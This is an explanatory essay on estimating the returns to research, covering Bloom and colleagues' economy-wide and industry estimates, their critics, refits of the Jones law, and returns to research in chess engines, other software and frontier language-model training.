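Bloom and colleagues measure research effort across the whole economy by dividing total investment in intellectual property, taken from official figures, by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. If investment were $100 billion and average earnings $50,000, research effort would equal two million researchers. An engineer paid twice the average counts as two researchers, so the method adjusts for talent as long as pay reflects it.

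The wage series is a proxy for researchers' pay, and college graduates were much rarer among workers in 1949 than in 2015. If researchers' pay rose faster than other graduates' pay, the calculation overstates the growth of effort and underestimates *r*.

Bloom and colleagues then divide the technology's growth rate by research effort to get what they call research productivity. They assume that λ is 1, in which case the Jones law becomes

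$$\text{research productivity} = \frac{g_A}{E} = \theta A^{-\beta}$$

The depletion parameter, β, is then the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the rate at which the technology improves. When growth is steady, research productivity falls as fast as effort rises, so β is the reciprocal of the growth ratio. Assuming a λ of 0.5 instead would halve β and leave *r* the same.

For the US economy they estimate β at 3.1, which makes *r* 0.32. They conclude that the country must double its research effort every 13 years to keep its growth rate constant. According to the blog Nintil, a 2020 follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund applied the same method outside the United States and found a similar result.

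### Chips, crops, firms and medicine

Economy-wide figures can hide what happens within each industry. Some economists had argued that total research grew only because the number of products grew, and that a constant number of researchers per product could still produce constant exponential growth. Bloom and colleagues tested this by studying narrow cases.

| Case | Measure of technology | β if λ = 1 | *r* | Extra effort needed to keep the growth rate constant after a 10 percent improvement |
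|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | Transistors per chip | 0.2 | 5 | 2% |
| Semiconductor industry, 1975–2011 | TFP | 0.4 | 2.5 | 4% |
| Publicly traded US firms | Sales, employment, stock market value or sales per worker | 0.9 to 1.8 | 0.6 to 1.1 | 9% to 19% |
| US economy since the 1930s | TFP | 3.1 | 0.32 | 34% |
| Soybeans, 1969–2009 | Yield per acre | 3.8 to 6.3 | 0.16 to 0.26 | 44% to 82% |
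| Corn, 1969–2009 | Yield per acre | 4.5 to 7.2 | 0.14 to 0.22 | 54% to 99% |

The ranges for crops come from two ways of counting research. Counting only research on breeding and genetic engineering gives the higher values of β, and including research on protecting crops, for example with pesticides, gives the lower ones. The narrow count grew faster. Erdil and colleagues say this often happens when a field is new, since a small specialty can grow many times over while the broader field around it grows slowly. The yield data don't show which count is right, and for corn the choice changes *r* by more than half.

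Bloom and colleagues divide each firm's research spending by wages and compare the result with growth in sales and other measures of the firm's size. Research productivity varies a lot between firms but falls by about 10 percent a year on average. These values of *r* are the hardest to interpret, because a firm can increase its sales by taking customers from a competitor, without the industry's technology improving.

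Medicine has no comparable *r*. Life expectancy has risen by a roughly constant number of years per decade rather than a constant percentage, so Bloom and colleagues measured progress in years of life saved. They measured research effort by publications or clinical trials, and found that research productivity for cancers and heart disease fell by a factor of 1.2 to 25.3, depending on the disease and the measure.

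### Why chips have high returns despite needing 18 times the researchers

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Chips have the highest *r* in the table, even though each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. That increase is the study's most quoted result, usually cited as proof that research has become less productive.

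The explanation is how much chips improved in the meantime. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip rose about a million-fold, or 20 doublings. Research effort rose 18-fold, or slightly more than four doublings, so each doubling of effort brought almost five doublings of the transistor count. Each doubling of the transistor count raised the research effort needed for the next by only about 15.5 percent, and 20 such increases compound to about 18-fold. In the economy as a whole, at a β of 3.1, each doubling of TFP multiplies the effort needed for the next by nearly nine.

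*r* depends on how progress is measured, so an *r* of 5 doesn't mean that chip researchers are nearly 20 times as useful as other researchers. When progress is measured by the semiconductor industry's TFP, *r* is only 2.5. If doubling the number of transistors made a computer 19 percent more useful to its buyers, *r* for usefulness would be about 1.25.

The loop gain, *e* × *r*, doesn't depend on which measure of progress is used. A measure that rises a quarter as fast (in percentage terms) has an *r* a quarter as large, but a 1 percent rise in it represents four times as much progress and so attracts four times as large a response, *e*. The calculation goes wrong only if *e* and *r* come from different measures, such as the *r* for transistors and the response of research budgets to TFP.

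The figure for chips may also be too high because chip designers gained better software and manufacturing equipment over these decades, and the calculation attributes all of the resulting progress to researchers. Some of that equipment came from research in other industries, which the 18-fold increase leaves out.

### The dispute over inputs and outputs

The most detailed criticism comes from Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*. Among other things, they question the 18-fold increase in chip researchers. This headline figure from Bloom and colleagues includes all research by the main chip companies, although only about 10 percent of Intel's patents in the 2010s were for semiconductors. A narrower version by Bloom and colleagues, which adjusts for this, gives an 8-fold increase.

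Guzey and colleagues then make three hypothetical, cumulative adjustments. If half of semiconductor research now goes into things like solar cells and sensors, the increase in effective research effort falls to 4-fold. If software companies have also attracted the best engineers, so that the typical chip researcher has dropped from the 99.75th to the 99.25th percentile of ability and produces a quarter as many ideas, effective effort has not grown at all. If large, ageing companies also make it twice as hard to turn ideas into products, effective effort has fallen to half its starting level.

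Bloom and colleagues answer that wages already account for talent, since less able researchers earn less. Guzey and colleagues reply that pay varies far less than ability. In 1976 Steve Wozniak, who soon afterwards co-founded Apple, earned $25,000 as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard, only 22 percent more than the average man with a four-year degree. One engineer's salary is weak evidence about averages, but Bloom and colleagues also offer no direct evidence that researchers' pay tracks their ability.

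Guzey and colleagues call it implausible that the number of chip researchers per doubling stayed constant, and they present the exercise as a test of how fragile the 18-fold figure is. In a reply printed with the essay, Bloom and colleagues ask whether anyone believes that no more researchers of equal ability worked on Moore's law in 2005 than in 1975. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much harder progress became.

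These corrections, which critics make in defense of research productivity, all imply a stronger feedback loop. If researchers achieved the same 20 doublings with less additional effort, *r* was higher. An 8-fold increase in effort implies an *r* of about 7, and a 4-fold increase implies an *r* of about 10.

#### What counts as an idea

Guzey and colleagues also object to the word "ideas". With the same transistor counts, research productivity fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 if one idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage, but rose about 64,000-fold if one idea adds a fixed number of transistors. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* similarly questions why a constant percentage should be the benchmark.

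In medicine, whether research productivity has risen or fallen depends on the unit used to measure ideas. Guzey and colleagues calculate that the number of researchers grew 4.2-fold while the yearly percentage gain in life expectancy grew 2.2-fold, so productivity fell by a factor of 1.9. With a logarithmic unit, in which each extra year of life takes more ideas than the last, they find that productivity rose by a factor of 1.2. They add that Bloom and colleagues picked the unit for medicine after seeing the historical trend. If a unit is chosen to keep the output of ideas roughly constant, productivity will fall whenever the number of researchers rises.

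Bloom and colleagues accept that ideas have no natural unit and say they are studying exponential growth. If it takes exponentially more research to produce only linear growth, they argue, then exponential growth is certainly getting harder to achieve. This answer is enough for estimating a feedback loop, which depends on percentage changes, but it doesn't support the popular claim that the world is running out of good ideas.

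#### Whether TFP measures technology

The criticism of TFP is more damaging, because the figure for the whole economy depends on it. US TFP fell by about 2 percent between 1973 and 1982. Over the same years, the number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose by 16 percent and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. Italy's TFP was 5 percent lower in 2019 than in 1970, although its output per person had doubled. Recessions, bad management and capital stuck in the wrong companies all reduce TFP, even when technology is improving.

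TFP also leaves out much of what people get for free. When readers switched from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to Wikipedia, they gained a far larger encyclopedia, but measured output fell because nobody pays for Wikipedia.

If technology has improved faster than TFP, then *r* is higher than 0.27. For *r* to reach 1, though, technology would have to have grown by 5.15 percent a year from 1948 to 2014, making it 27 times as good instead of 2.5 times. Errors in TFP can also make *r* too high. Erdil and colleagues note that some economists credit part of TFP growth to better use of existing resources, which leaves less growth for research to explain. The estimate may also be too high because American companies use inventions from other countries, where research may have grown faster.

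Guzey and colleagues also argue that studying single industries teaches us little about research in general, because new industries replace old ones. A study of vacuum tubes would have found diminishing returns just before transistors replaced them. Nicholas Bloom agreed in an interview that individual areas obviously slow down, and said the question is whether new fields make up for it. He and his colleagues therefore base their general conclusion on economy-wide data, which is why the weaknesses of TFP matter so much.

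### Refitting the economy-wide data

Erdil and colleagues tested how well the US data support the Jones law. They added random shocks to the equation, because TFP falls in some years, and found the values of λ and β that made the observed history most likely. The best fit has a β of 5.42 (standard error 2.51), a λ of 1.33 (standard error 0.82) and an *r* of about 0.25, close to the simple growth ratio.

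But a version of the equation in which research effort has no effect fits almost as well. If effort had no effect, including it would still improve the fit by at least as much as observed about 13 percent of the time, by chance alone (*p* = 0.13). At the usual 5 percent threshold, Erdil and colleagues can't reject a λ of zero. They conclude that anyone who believes growth in the number of researchers drove American productivity must have other reasons for believing it.

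The cause is that research effort and technology both rose smoothly for decades. The steady growth could mean that ideas became much harder to find and a growing number of researchers made up for it, or that ideas did not become harder to find and the extra researchers contributed nothing. Either would produce the same smooth curve. To tell them apart, an economist has to find years when effort rose or fell much more than usual while technology stayed on its trend, and then look at growth afterward.

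The data contain very few such years. The correlation between the two series is 0.974, where 1 would mean that they moved in perfect step. Erdil and colleagues give a rule of thumb for how much independent information is left:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = n\,(1 - \rho^2) = 67 \times (1 - 0.974^2) \approx 3$$

Here *n* is the number of yearly observations and ρ is the correlation. For estimating λ and β separately, 67 years of data provide about as much information as three.

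The ratio of the two parameters is much easier to estimate precisely, as long as effort has some effect. Erdil and colleagues repeated their estimate on 100 artificial data sets to see how much chance could change it. In six of them λ was negative, which would mean that researchers slow progress. Without those six, the median *r* is 0.251 with a standard error of 0.056, so the true value probably lies between about 0.14 and 0.36.

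Leaving them out is reasonable, because other studies provide evidence that researchers matter. Émigré chemists and extra medical grants both led to more patents. But those studies don't establish that intellectual property spending divided by graduates' wages is the right measure of effort for a whole economy. The standard error of 0.056 assumes that this measure and TFP are both correct, so the real uncertainty is larger. Even so, at the top of the range the loop gain would exceed 1 only if *e* were above 2.8.

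With human researchers, *e* for the whole economy is probably far lower than that. When productivity rises by 1 percent, research budgets may rise by 1 percent too, but wages also rise, so the larger budget pays for about the same number of people. The 30-fold growth in research effort since 1948 must have come mostly from other sources, such as a larger population, more university graduates and a larger share of income spent on research.

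### New evidence from individual firms

Two recent studies using confidential records of US companies find that research productivity has risen rather than declined. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* follows the patents of all American firms over 45 years. Patents per unit of research input have been rising, and the percentage increase in patents that accompanies a 1 percent increase in research has stayed flat or risen. Firms whose patents grow faster also raise their output per worker faster, and this relationship has been fairly steady. A first version of the paper appeared as a Census Bureau working paper in 2025, and the blog Marginal Revolution quoted the revised results in April 2026.

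The steady relationship is a useful check, because rising patent counts alone could reflect changes in patent law or in companies' legal strategies. But the study measures how patents respond to research within firms, which is closer to λ than to *r*. The percentage improvement in a technology that each patent represents can also vary. If the industry now needs ten patents to make the progress it once made with five, patents per researcher can double while progress per researcher stays the same.

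Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, measure how a manufacturer's productivity responds to its own research, without relying on patents. This response, measured as an elasticity, rose sharply between 1976 and 2018, as did the extra output from each additional dollar of research. Yet productivity growth in the economy stagnated. They attribute this to competitors' research also becoming more effective, which makes each company's inventions obsolete sooner. For the feedback loop, this means that more of each year's effort goes into replacing knowledge that has just lost its value.

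A hypothetical example shows how both sets of results can be true. Two equally large companies make up an industry, and one does research that raises its output by 10 percent. If half of that gain is sales taken from its rival, whose product is now out of date, the industry's output rises by 2.5 percent instead of 5. Someone who studied only the innovator would still find high returns to research.

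An essay in the magazine Asterisk suggests that ideas may be harder to sell rather than harder to find. If so, fixing slow growth would depend more on markets and competition than on the number of researchers. The estimate of *r* for the whole economy would change much less. It compares total effort with total productivity, so it includes every obstacle between a discovery and its use, and it can be 0.3 even when researchers are inventive.

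## Returns to extra researchers in algorithms and software

Writing software resembles AI research more than growing corn or making chips does, and estimates of *r* for software are well above the estimate of about 0.3 for the whole US economy. The estimate is about 0.8 for a chess engine with unusually good records, and rougher estimates for four other kinds of software range from 1.1 to 3.5. If AI did all the research on a fixed stock of computers, the loop gain would equal *r*, so the threshold of 1 lies within the range of these estimates. Small changes in how economists measure progress or effort can move an estimate across that threshold.

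### Measuring how much software has improved

Researchers usually measure gains in algorithmic efficiency by how much less computing a fixed result needs. If an old program takes eight hours to plan an airline's timetable and a new one takes two hours on the same machine, efficiency has risen fourfold. Using the same machine excludes the effect of faster chips. The measure also works for machine learning. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown reported that researchers could match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, with 44 times less computing than the original.

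Other measures can make the same progress look very different. Each time a chess program's speed doubles, it can examine twice as many positions, but its rating rises by a roughly constant number of points. Repeated doublings therefore look exponential when measured by positions examined and linear when measured by rating. Percentage accuracy is particularly awkward because it can't exceed 100. Going from 90 to 95 percent raises accuracy by less than 6 percent but halves the number of errors.

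Grace (2013) argues in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* that progress that slows down when measured on one scale always speeds up on some other. To predict whether self-improvement would accelerate, she suggests measuring progress in the same units as the inputs. When computers do the research, this is a reason to measure progress by the amount of computing it saves.

Even then, a single number leaves out how much progress varies between tasks and tests. Erdil and colleagues point out that a new method may save much more computing on large tasks than on small ones, and that a narrow test can become easier while a broader one stays almost as hard.

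### How unevenly algorithms improve

An algorithm is a step-by-step method for solving a problem. Bubble sort puts a list of *n* items in order by repeatedly swapping neighbouring items, which takes roughly *n*² steps. Merge sort sorts small pieces of the list and combines them, which takes roughly *n* log *n* steps. Merge sort needs about 100 times fewer steps for a thousand items and about 50,000 times fewer for a million.

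*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) uses 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace improvements like this for 113 problems. Almost half saw little or no progress after the first algorithm. Algorithms for another 14 percent improved by more than 1,000 percent a year on average, because researchers found a way to avoid running times that grew exponentially with the size of the problem.

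For problems with a thousand items, the median algorithm improvement was 6 percent a year, and algorithms for 18 percent of the problems improved faster than computer hardware. For a billion items, the median was 28 percent a year, and algorithms for 43 percent of the problems outpaced hardware improvement.

These figures count steps but not the time each step takes. That can exaggerate progress, as with a 1990 method for multiplying matrices that is too cumbersome to use. But Sherry and Thompson made a more detailed count for 65 percent of the problems and found nearly the same improvements.

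Improvements were also rare, averaging 1.44 per problem after its first algorithm and often coming decades apart. In the 1970s, researchers improved the algorithms for 34 percent of the problems already known. That share fell in later decades, perhaps because the easier discoveries had run out. Researchers may also have moved to approximate methods, either because those were more promising or because progress on exact ones had stalled.

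Some algorithms have already reached the theoretical optimum, where further research can't reduce the number of steps, and the Jones law doesn't include such a limit. A field's *r* could therefore be high for decades and then suddenly drop to zero.

Grace's study covers fewer problems but includes programs that people use in practice.

| Area | Progress before 2013 | Role of hardware |
|---|---|---|
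| Logic puzzles (SAT) | 5–15% a year in competitions | Little, since the competitions used similar machines |
| Chess | About 50 rating points a year for four decades | About half, though the estimates are noisy |
| Go | About one handicap stone a year for three decades | About half |
| Factoring large numbers | Record grew by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades | Unclear |
| Physics simulations | Large speedups in examples selected for their success | About half |
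| Planning problems with whole-number choices | Speed roughly doubled each year for some programs | None, since the comparisons used the same modern hardware |
| Machine learning | Steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy | Not separated |

Machine learning has sped up since then, as AI Impacts notes. Some of the other figures are probably too high because people tend to write about the problems that have improved most. SAT solvers, which look for a way to satisfy a long list of logical conditions, are an example. One researcher chose a collection of problems to illustrate progress, and the time to solve one of them fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to 0.01 seconds in 2001, though it is unclear what hardware was used. Progress was much slower in the competitions between 2007 and 2011. Grace compared 189 industrial and handcrafted problems that appeared in consecutive competitions and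 found that solving them took 35 percent less time after two years.

Neither study estimates *r*, because neither has matching data on research effort. Grace explains that such data are rare because, even if a chess program belongs to one person, it is hard to know how much time that person spent on it and how many of its ideas came from other programmers.

### The Stockfish chess engine

Stockfish is one of the strongest chess programs, and anyone can read and change its code. When a developer proposes a change, a platform called Fishtest plays the new version against the old one to see whether it wins more often. Stockfish therefore has unusually detailed records of its progress and the work that went into it.

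#### Converting ratings into efficiency

The records give Stockfish's strength as an Elo rating, a number that predicts the results of games. A player who is 100 points ahead should score about 64 percent. Erdil and colleagues converted gains in Elo into computing saved, using the rating that Stockfish gains from extra computing:

$$\frac{A_2}{A_1} = e^{\Delta \text{Elo}/143}$$

A gain of about 99 Elo points counts as a doubling of efficiency, because doubling the computing power would have raised the rating by the same amount. A gain of 200 points counts as a fourfold improvement.

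A major contributor to Stockfish recommended this conversion, but Grace mentions a rule of thumb from chess forums that doubling processor speed adds only 60 Elo points. Under that rule, the same rise in Elo would represent 1.65 times as many doublings of efficiency, so any estimate of *r* would be 1.65 times as high.

The rule of thumb comes from older engines, so it is probably less suitable for Stockfish. Experiments on early chess programs also found that extra speed added fewer Elo points once programs became strong. If that is true of Stockfish, each Elo point gained later represents more computing saved than one gained earlier, and the fixed conversion would understate recent progress and make *r* look too low.

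#### Fitting the Jones law

Erdil and colleagues measured research effort as the number of tests that Fishtest completed per day, averaged over the previous 30 days. They had 255 measurements of Stockfish's efficiency, starting in 2013.

Efficiency jumped in 2020, when Stockfish began to use a small neural network to judge positions. Such a jump would be almost impossible in a model that allows only small random shocks, and could distort that model's estimates of λ and β. Erdil and colleagues therefore allowed for occasional large upward jumps, but simulations of their fitted model rarely produced one as large as the jump in 2020. Large jumps are also rare in machine learning, where the model in Epoch AI's *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* implies that about one improvement in fifty is more than ten times the size of recent ones.

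They then used maximum likelihood, the method they had applied to US productivity, to find the values that make the recorded history most probable.

| Parameter | Estimate | Standard error | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.392 | 0.079 | Doubling the tests per day makes current progress 1.31 times as fast |
| β | 0.476 | 0.066 | Each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by 28 percent for a given number of tests |
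| *r* | 0.825 | 0.15 | Doubling the tests eventually multiplies efficiency by 1.77 |

The true *r* probably lies between about 0.5 and 1.1, so it could be above or below the threshold. If each doubling of computing added 60 Elo points, the central estimate would be 1.36.

The data can separate λ from β better than the US productivity data could, because the number of tests did not rise in step with efficiency. If tests had no effect, evidence at least this strong would arise by chance only about 0.4 percent of the time (*p* = 0.004).

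Erdil and colleagues also fitted the model to the first 80 percent of the measurements and checked how well it predicted the rest. The later measurements were about 16 times more probable under a model that included the number of tests than under one that left it out. This is useful evidence, but they caution that a different model or extra controls could overturn the result.

#### Why dividing the growth rates gives 2.4

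Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and the number of tests by 23 percent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an *r* of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value and far above the threshold.

The division is reliable only once a technology has settled near its long-run growth rate. With an *r* of 0.825, if the number of tests grows 23 percent a year, it can sustain efficiency growth of only 19 percent a year. Stockfish's efficiency grew much faster than that because, according to the fitted model, the project was young and still making its easier improvements.

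A decade was too short for growth to settle. With λ at 0.392, a small gap between current and long-run growth takes about eight years to halve. Without random shocks, the fitted parameters produce average growth of 55 percent over ten years only if growth starts at about 160 percent a year and ends at about 30 percent. The jump in 2020 made the real history less orderly, but using the growth ratio still means treating a temporary burst of progress as something that more tests could sustain.

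#### Tests are closer to computing than to researchers

The input that Erdil and colleagues call research effort is the number of tests, which depends heavily on how many computers are available. If someone lends Fishtest a thousand more machines, the number of tests can rise without any new developers, while ten talented new programmers sharing the existing machines may not raise it at all, even if their ideas are better. The λ of 0.392 therefore mostly describes the effect of extra testing rather than extra people.

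The distinction would not matter if the numbers of developers and tests grew at the same rate. But if the number of developers grew only half as fast as the number of tests, dividing by developer growth would double the ratio from 2.4 to 4.8. The higher ratio would overstate the developers' contribution, because part of the progress came from extra computing.

Reverse causation is also possible, since a quickly improving engine may attract more proposals to test. Erdil and colleagues looked for an outside influence on testing that would let them correct for this, but did not find a suitable one with enough data.

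### Estimates for four other kinds of software

Most kinds of software have less frequent records of progress than chess. For four of these kinds, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement over several years, which they combined with the number of people who published papers on each.

Computer vision programs interpret images, for example by recognizing the animal in a photograph. Their efficiency is measured by how much computing it takes to train them to a given accuracy. Reinforcement learning programs learn by trial and error, for example by playing a video game repeatedly and keeping the strategies that score well. Their efficiency is measured by how much experience they need.

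The other two kinds of software solve problems directly instead of learning from examples. A SAT solver can work out which guests to invite when Anna or Ben must come, Ben and Carla can't both come, and hundreds of similar conditions apply. With 100 possible guests there are about 10<sup>30</sup> guest lists, far too many to check one by one. Linear programming finds the best way to use limited resources, such as how much bread and cake a bakery should make from its flour and oven time. Progress in both is measured by how fast programs solve such problems.

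| Software | Time for efficiency to double | Median *r* | 90 percent range | Growth ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | 1.51 |

SAT solvers have the highest *r*, even though computer vision improved much faster, because their number of authors grew much more slowly. The growth ratios imply that it rose by about 9 percent a year for SAT solvers, compared with about 90 percent for computer vision.

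#### How one observation can narrow the range

With a single growth rate for each kind of software, many combinations of λ and β fit equally well, so maximum likelihood doesn't give a unique answer. Erdil and colleagues used Bayesian inference instead. This method starts with a prior, which is how plausible each value is before seeing the data, and then gives more weight to values that make the data likely. Their prior was deliberately vague, with a median *r* of 1 and a 90 percent range from 0.03 to 37.5.

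Efficiency in computer vision doubled every nine months. Given how fast the number of authors grew, an *r* of 0.1 would make efficiency double every 11 years in the long run, and an *r* of 20 would make it double about every three weeks. Either value would fit the observed rate only with a very unusual starting point or extraordinary luck. Discarding such values narrows the range of *r* to between 0.82 and 2.42.

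The observation constrains the individual values of λ and β much less tightly. For computer vision, λ could still be anywhere from 0.29 to 6.02, because a high λ with a high β can produce the same growth as a low λ with a low β.

One observation also can't be used to test whether the Jones law is the right model. The prior assumes that a typical field starts out growing at about its long-run rate, which is why three of the four medians are close to the growth ratio, the method that overestimated *r* almost threefold for chess. The exception is linear programming, where the median is about 30 percent lower.

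The danger is greatest for SAT solvers and linear programming. If their λ were the same as in chess, a small gap between current and long-run growth would take more than 20 years to halve, compared with less than three years for computer vision. The highest of the four estimates is therefore one of the least trustworthy. The danger is smaller for computer vision because its research effort grew quickly.

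Epoch AI gives more weight to the Stockfish estimate than to these four because the Stockfish data are better. It considers an *r* above 1 very plausible for software, but does not regard the data as strong evidence that software alone could sustain accelerating growth.

### Counting the people who write papers

Erdil and colleagues counted authors in OpenAlex, a public database that labels papers by topic. For computer vision, they counted everyone with a paper labelled both "computer vision" and "deep learning". Each of the other three kinds of software had a single label.

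Such counts include people who only use the software, so a doctor who trains an existing network to read X-rays counts as much as the inventor of a better network. They also leave out programmers who don't publish, which matters for linear programming because companies sell some of the leading programs. Someone who spends a week on a paper counts as much as someone who works on the problem all year.

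These errors would not affect *r* if they stayed the same over time, since only the growth in effort matters. But a new method usually attracts users faster than people who improve it, so counting users would overstate the growth of effort and make *r* too low. The choice of label can have the same effect. Few papers mentioned deep learning in 2012, so the computer vision count started from a very small base. The published growth ratio implies that the count rose almost 600-fold in a decade, and part of that rise must have come from existing vision researchers switching to deep learning.

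An earlier study, the 2020 master's thesis of Erdil's co-author Tamay Besiroglu, found much slower growth. Besiroglu examined whether machine-learning models were becoming harder to find. He also counted authors, but compared the counts with scores on standard tests, including 56 measures of progress in computer vision. According to What's New Under the Sun's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, research effort in computer vision grew about tenfold but progress did not speed up, so improvement per researcher fell. Besiroglu found the same pattern in language processing and in machine learning on networks of connected data.

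Researchers have probably shifted some effort to work that the standard tests don't measure, which could explain part of the apparent fall in research productivity. But for productivity to have stayed constant while effort rose tenfold, the share of effort aimed at those tests would have had to fall by 90 percent, and a shift that large would be surprising.

Besiroglu's result is still compatible with a high *r*, because research productivity also fell in computer chips, where *r* was about 5. Calculating *r* for computer vision requires comparing the tenfold rise in effort with the total improvement in efficiency, which test scores don't directly measure.

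The table below shows how much these choices affect the growth ratio. Each row changes one measurement and keeps everything else as Erdil and colleagues had it. The periods don't match exactly, so the results are illustrations rather than new estimates of *r*.

| Software | Published ratio | Changed measurement | New ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.45 | Authors grow 10-fold in a decade, as in Besiroglu's count | 4.0 |
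| Computer vision | 1.45 | Efficiency grows 44-fold in seven years, as in Hernandez and Brown's comparison with AlexNet | 0.85 |
| SAT solvers | 4.17 | Speed grows 5–15% a year, as in Grace's competition data | 0.6–1.7 |
| Linear programming | 1.51 | Speed doubles every year, as in Grace's planning problems with whole-number choices | 9.5 |

There is good reason to doubt the original measurement for SAT solvers, because Erdil and colleagues inferred the two-year doubling time by combining Moore's law, which also has a two-year doubling time, with a statement that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware. Grace's competition data measure solvers more directly, but they cover only 2007 to 2011, and she warns that her method somewhat understates progress. The true rate may lie between the two estimates.

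The last row is less realistic, because Grace's planning problems had attracted attention for how quickly progress on them was being made. But they are closely related to linear programming, differing mainly in that some quantities, such as the number of trucks to send, must be whole numbers. Even similar problems can therefore give very different values of *r*.

### Researchers, hardware and borrowed ideas

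Better computers help researchers find better algorithms, because researchers can test more ideas in a day and some methods work well only on fast machines. Grace found that algorithms had contributed 50% to about 100% as much as hardware. Epoch AI sees this similarity as a sign that the two depend on each other.

Overcoming Bias' *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms* offers one explanation, which is that programmers may always have plenty of good ideas for algorithms but must wait for hardware fast enough to explore them. If so, algorithms should improve fastest where hardware does. Computers have recently gained more from doing many calculations at once than from doing each one faster. Algorithms that can split up their work should therefore have kept improving at the old pace, while improvement should have slowed for those that must work step by step.

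Suppose that researchers and hardware both contribute to long-run progress:

$$g_A = r_N\, g_N + r_C\, g_C$$

Here *g<sub>N</sub>* and *g<sub>C</sub>* are the growth rates of the number of researchers and of computing power, and *r<sub>N</sub>* and *r<sub>C</sub>* are the returns to each. For SAT solvers, if efficiency and computing power both double every two years (about 35 percent a year, continuously compounded) and the number of authors grows by about 8 percent a year, many pairs of *r<sub>N</sub>* and *r<sub>C</sub>* fit these rates exactly.

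| Return to researchers (*r<sub>N</sub>*) | Return to computing (*r<sub>C</sub>*) | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 0 | Researchers produced all the progress |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | A 1 percent increase in either input has the same effect |
| 0 | 1 | Hardware growth explains all the progress |

In the first row, a strong feedback loop could occur even with a fixed stock of computers. In the second, doubling both researchers and computing would still multiply efficiency by about 3, but doubling researchers alone would multiply it by only 1.75. We can't tell from growth rates alone which row is closest to the truth.

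Borrowed ideas cause a similar problem, because counting only a field's own researchers makes *r* look too high when many of the field's ideas come from elsewhere. The neural network that Stockfish adopted in 2020 used a method from computer shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Fishtest recorded the work of testing and refining it for chess, but not the research that produced it. Computer vision likewise gained from general research on neural networks.

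A broader count would include more of the research behind each idea, but also more research unrelated to the measured progress. A narrow measure of output misses the benefits of the field's ideas to other fields. If a method that speeds up a SAT solver also helps engineers check new chips, the solver's efficiency reflects only the speedup.

Separating these influences would require a change in one of them that was unrelated to the others. For example, if the owner of many Fishtest machines withdrew them for private reasons, testing would suddenly fall while the developers and their ideas stayed the same. The resulting slowdown would show how much progress depended on computing. A similar change in the number of developers, with the machines unchanged, would show what the developers contributed.

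## Researchers and computing power in frontier AI development

The companies that build the most capable AI models have been doubling or tripling their staff every year. Their researchers also need a lot of computing power, because ideas for training a model are hard to test without training one. This makes *r*, the returns to research, hard to estimate. Economists disagree about how quickly language models have become more efficient, and about how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power.

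### How fast language models become cheaper to train

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, compared 230 models and found that algorithmic efficiency had roughly tripled every year, a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Several later analyses of self-improving AI relied on that figure.

Newer estimates of yearly algorithmic progress fall on both sides of the 2024 estimate led by Anson Ho. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested individual innovations in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and found slower progress, especially for small models. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate a 3.5-fold yearly gain, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed about fourfold in 2025, as quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). The main method in *A Rosetta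 Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives sixfold. In February 2026, Ho raised his best guess to tenfold in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The highest figures, 16-fold to 60-fold, come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Uncertainty | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | About 1.5-fold | Not given as a range | Pre-training |
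| Gundlach and colleagues, typical notable models of 2023 | 2.1-fold (2.5-fold as quoted by Cunningham and colleagues) | Sensitive to extrapolation | Pre-training |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | Pre-training |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3.5-fold (3-fold as listed by Epoch AI) | 2 to 40 | Mostly pre-training |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 2 to 50 | Mostly pre-training |
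| Ho, 2026 | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | All training |
| MIRI | 16-fold to 60-fold | Depends on the capability level | Catching up with earlier models |

A model learns to predict text in pre-training, then to follow instructions or reason through problems in post-training. Including both stages raises the estimate, since the first reasoning models brought a gain equivalent to about ten times more computing on some tests. But companies publish little about how much computing they use in post-training, so Ho's tenfold figure is partly a judgement, which he says might change from one day to the next.

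### Why the estimates disagree

Most of these estimates come from comparing published models. One method is to choose a level of capability, find the models that reached it with the least computing, and measure how fast the requirement fell. With only a few models at each level, the result can be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the computing. If efficiency improved that much every month for a year, it would rise by a factor of 5<sup>12</sup>, or about 240 million.

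The other method fits an equation relating capability to computing power and time. Ho and colleagues assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time, which is false. Whitfill has argued that correcting this could lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

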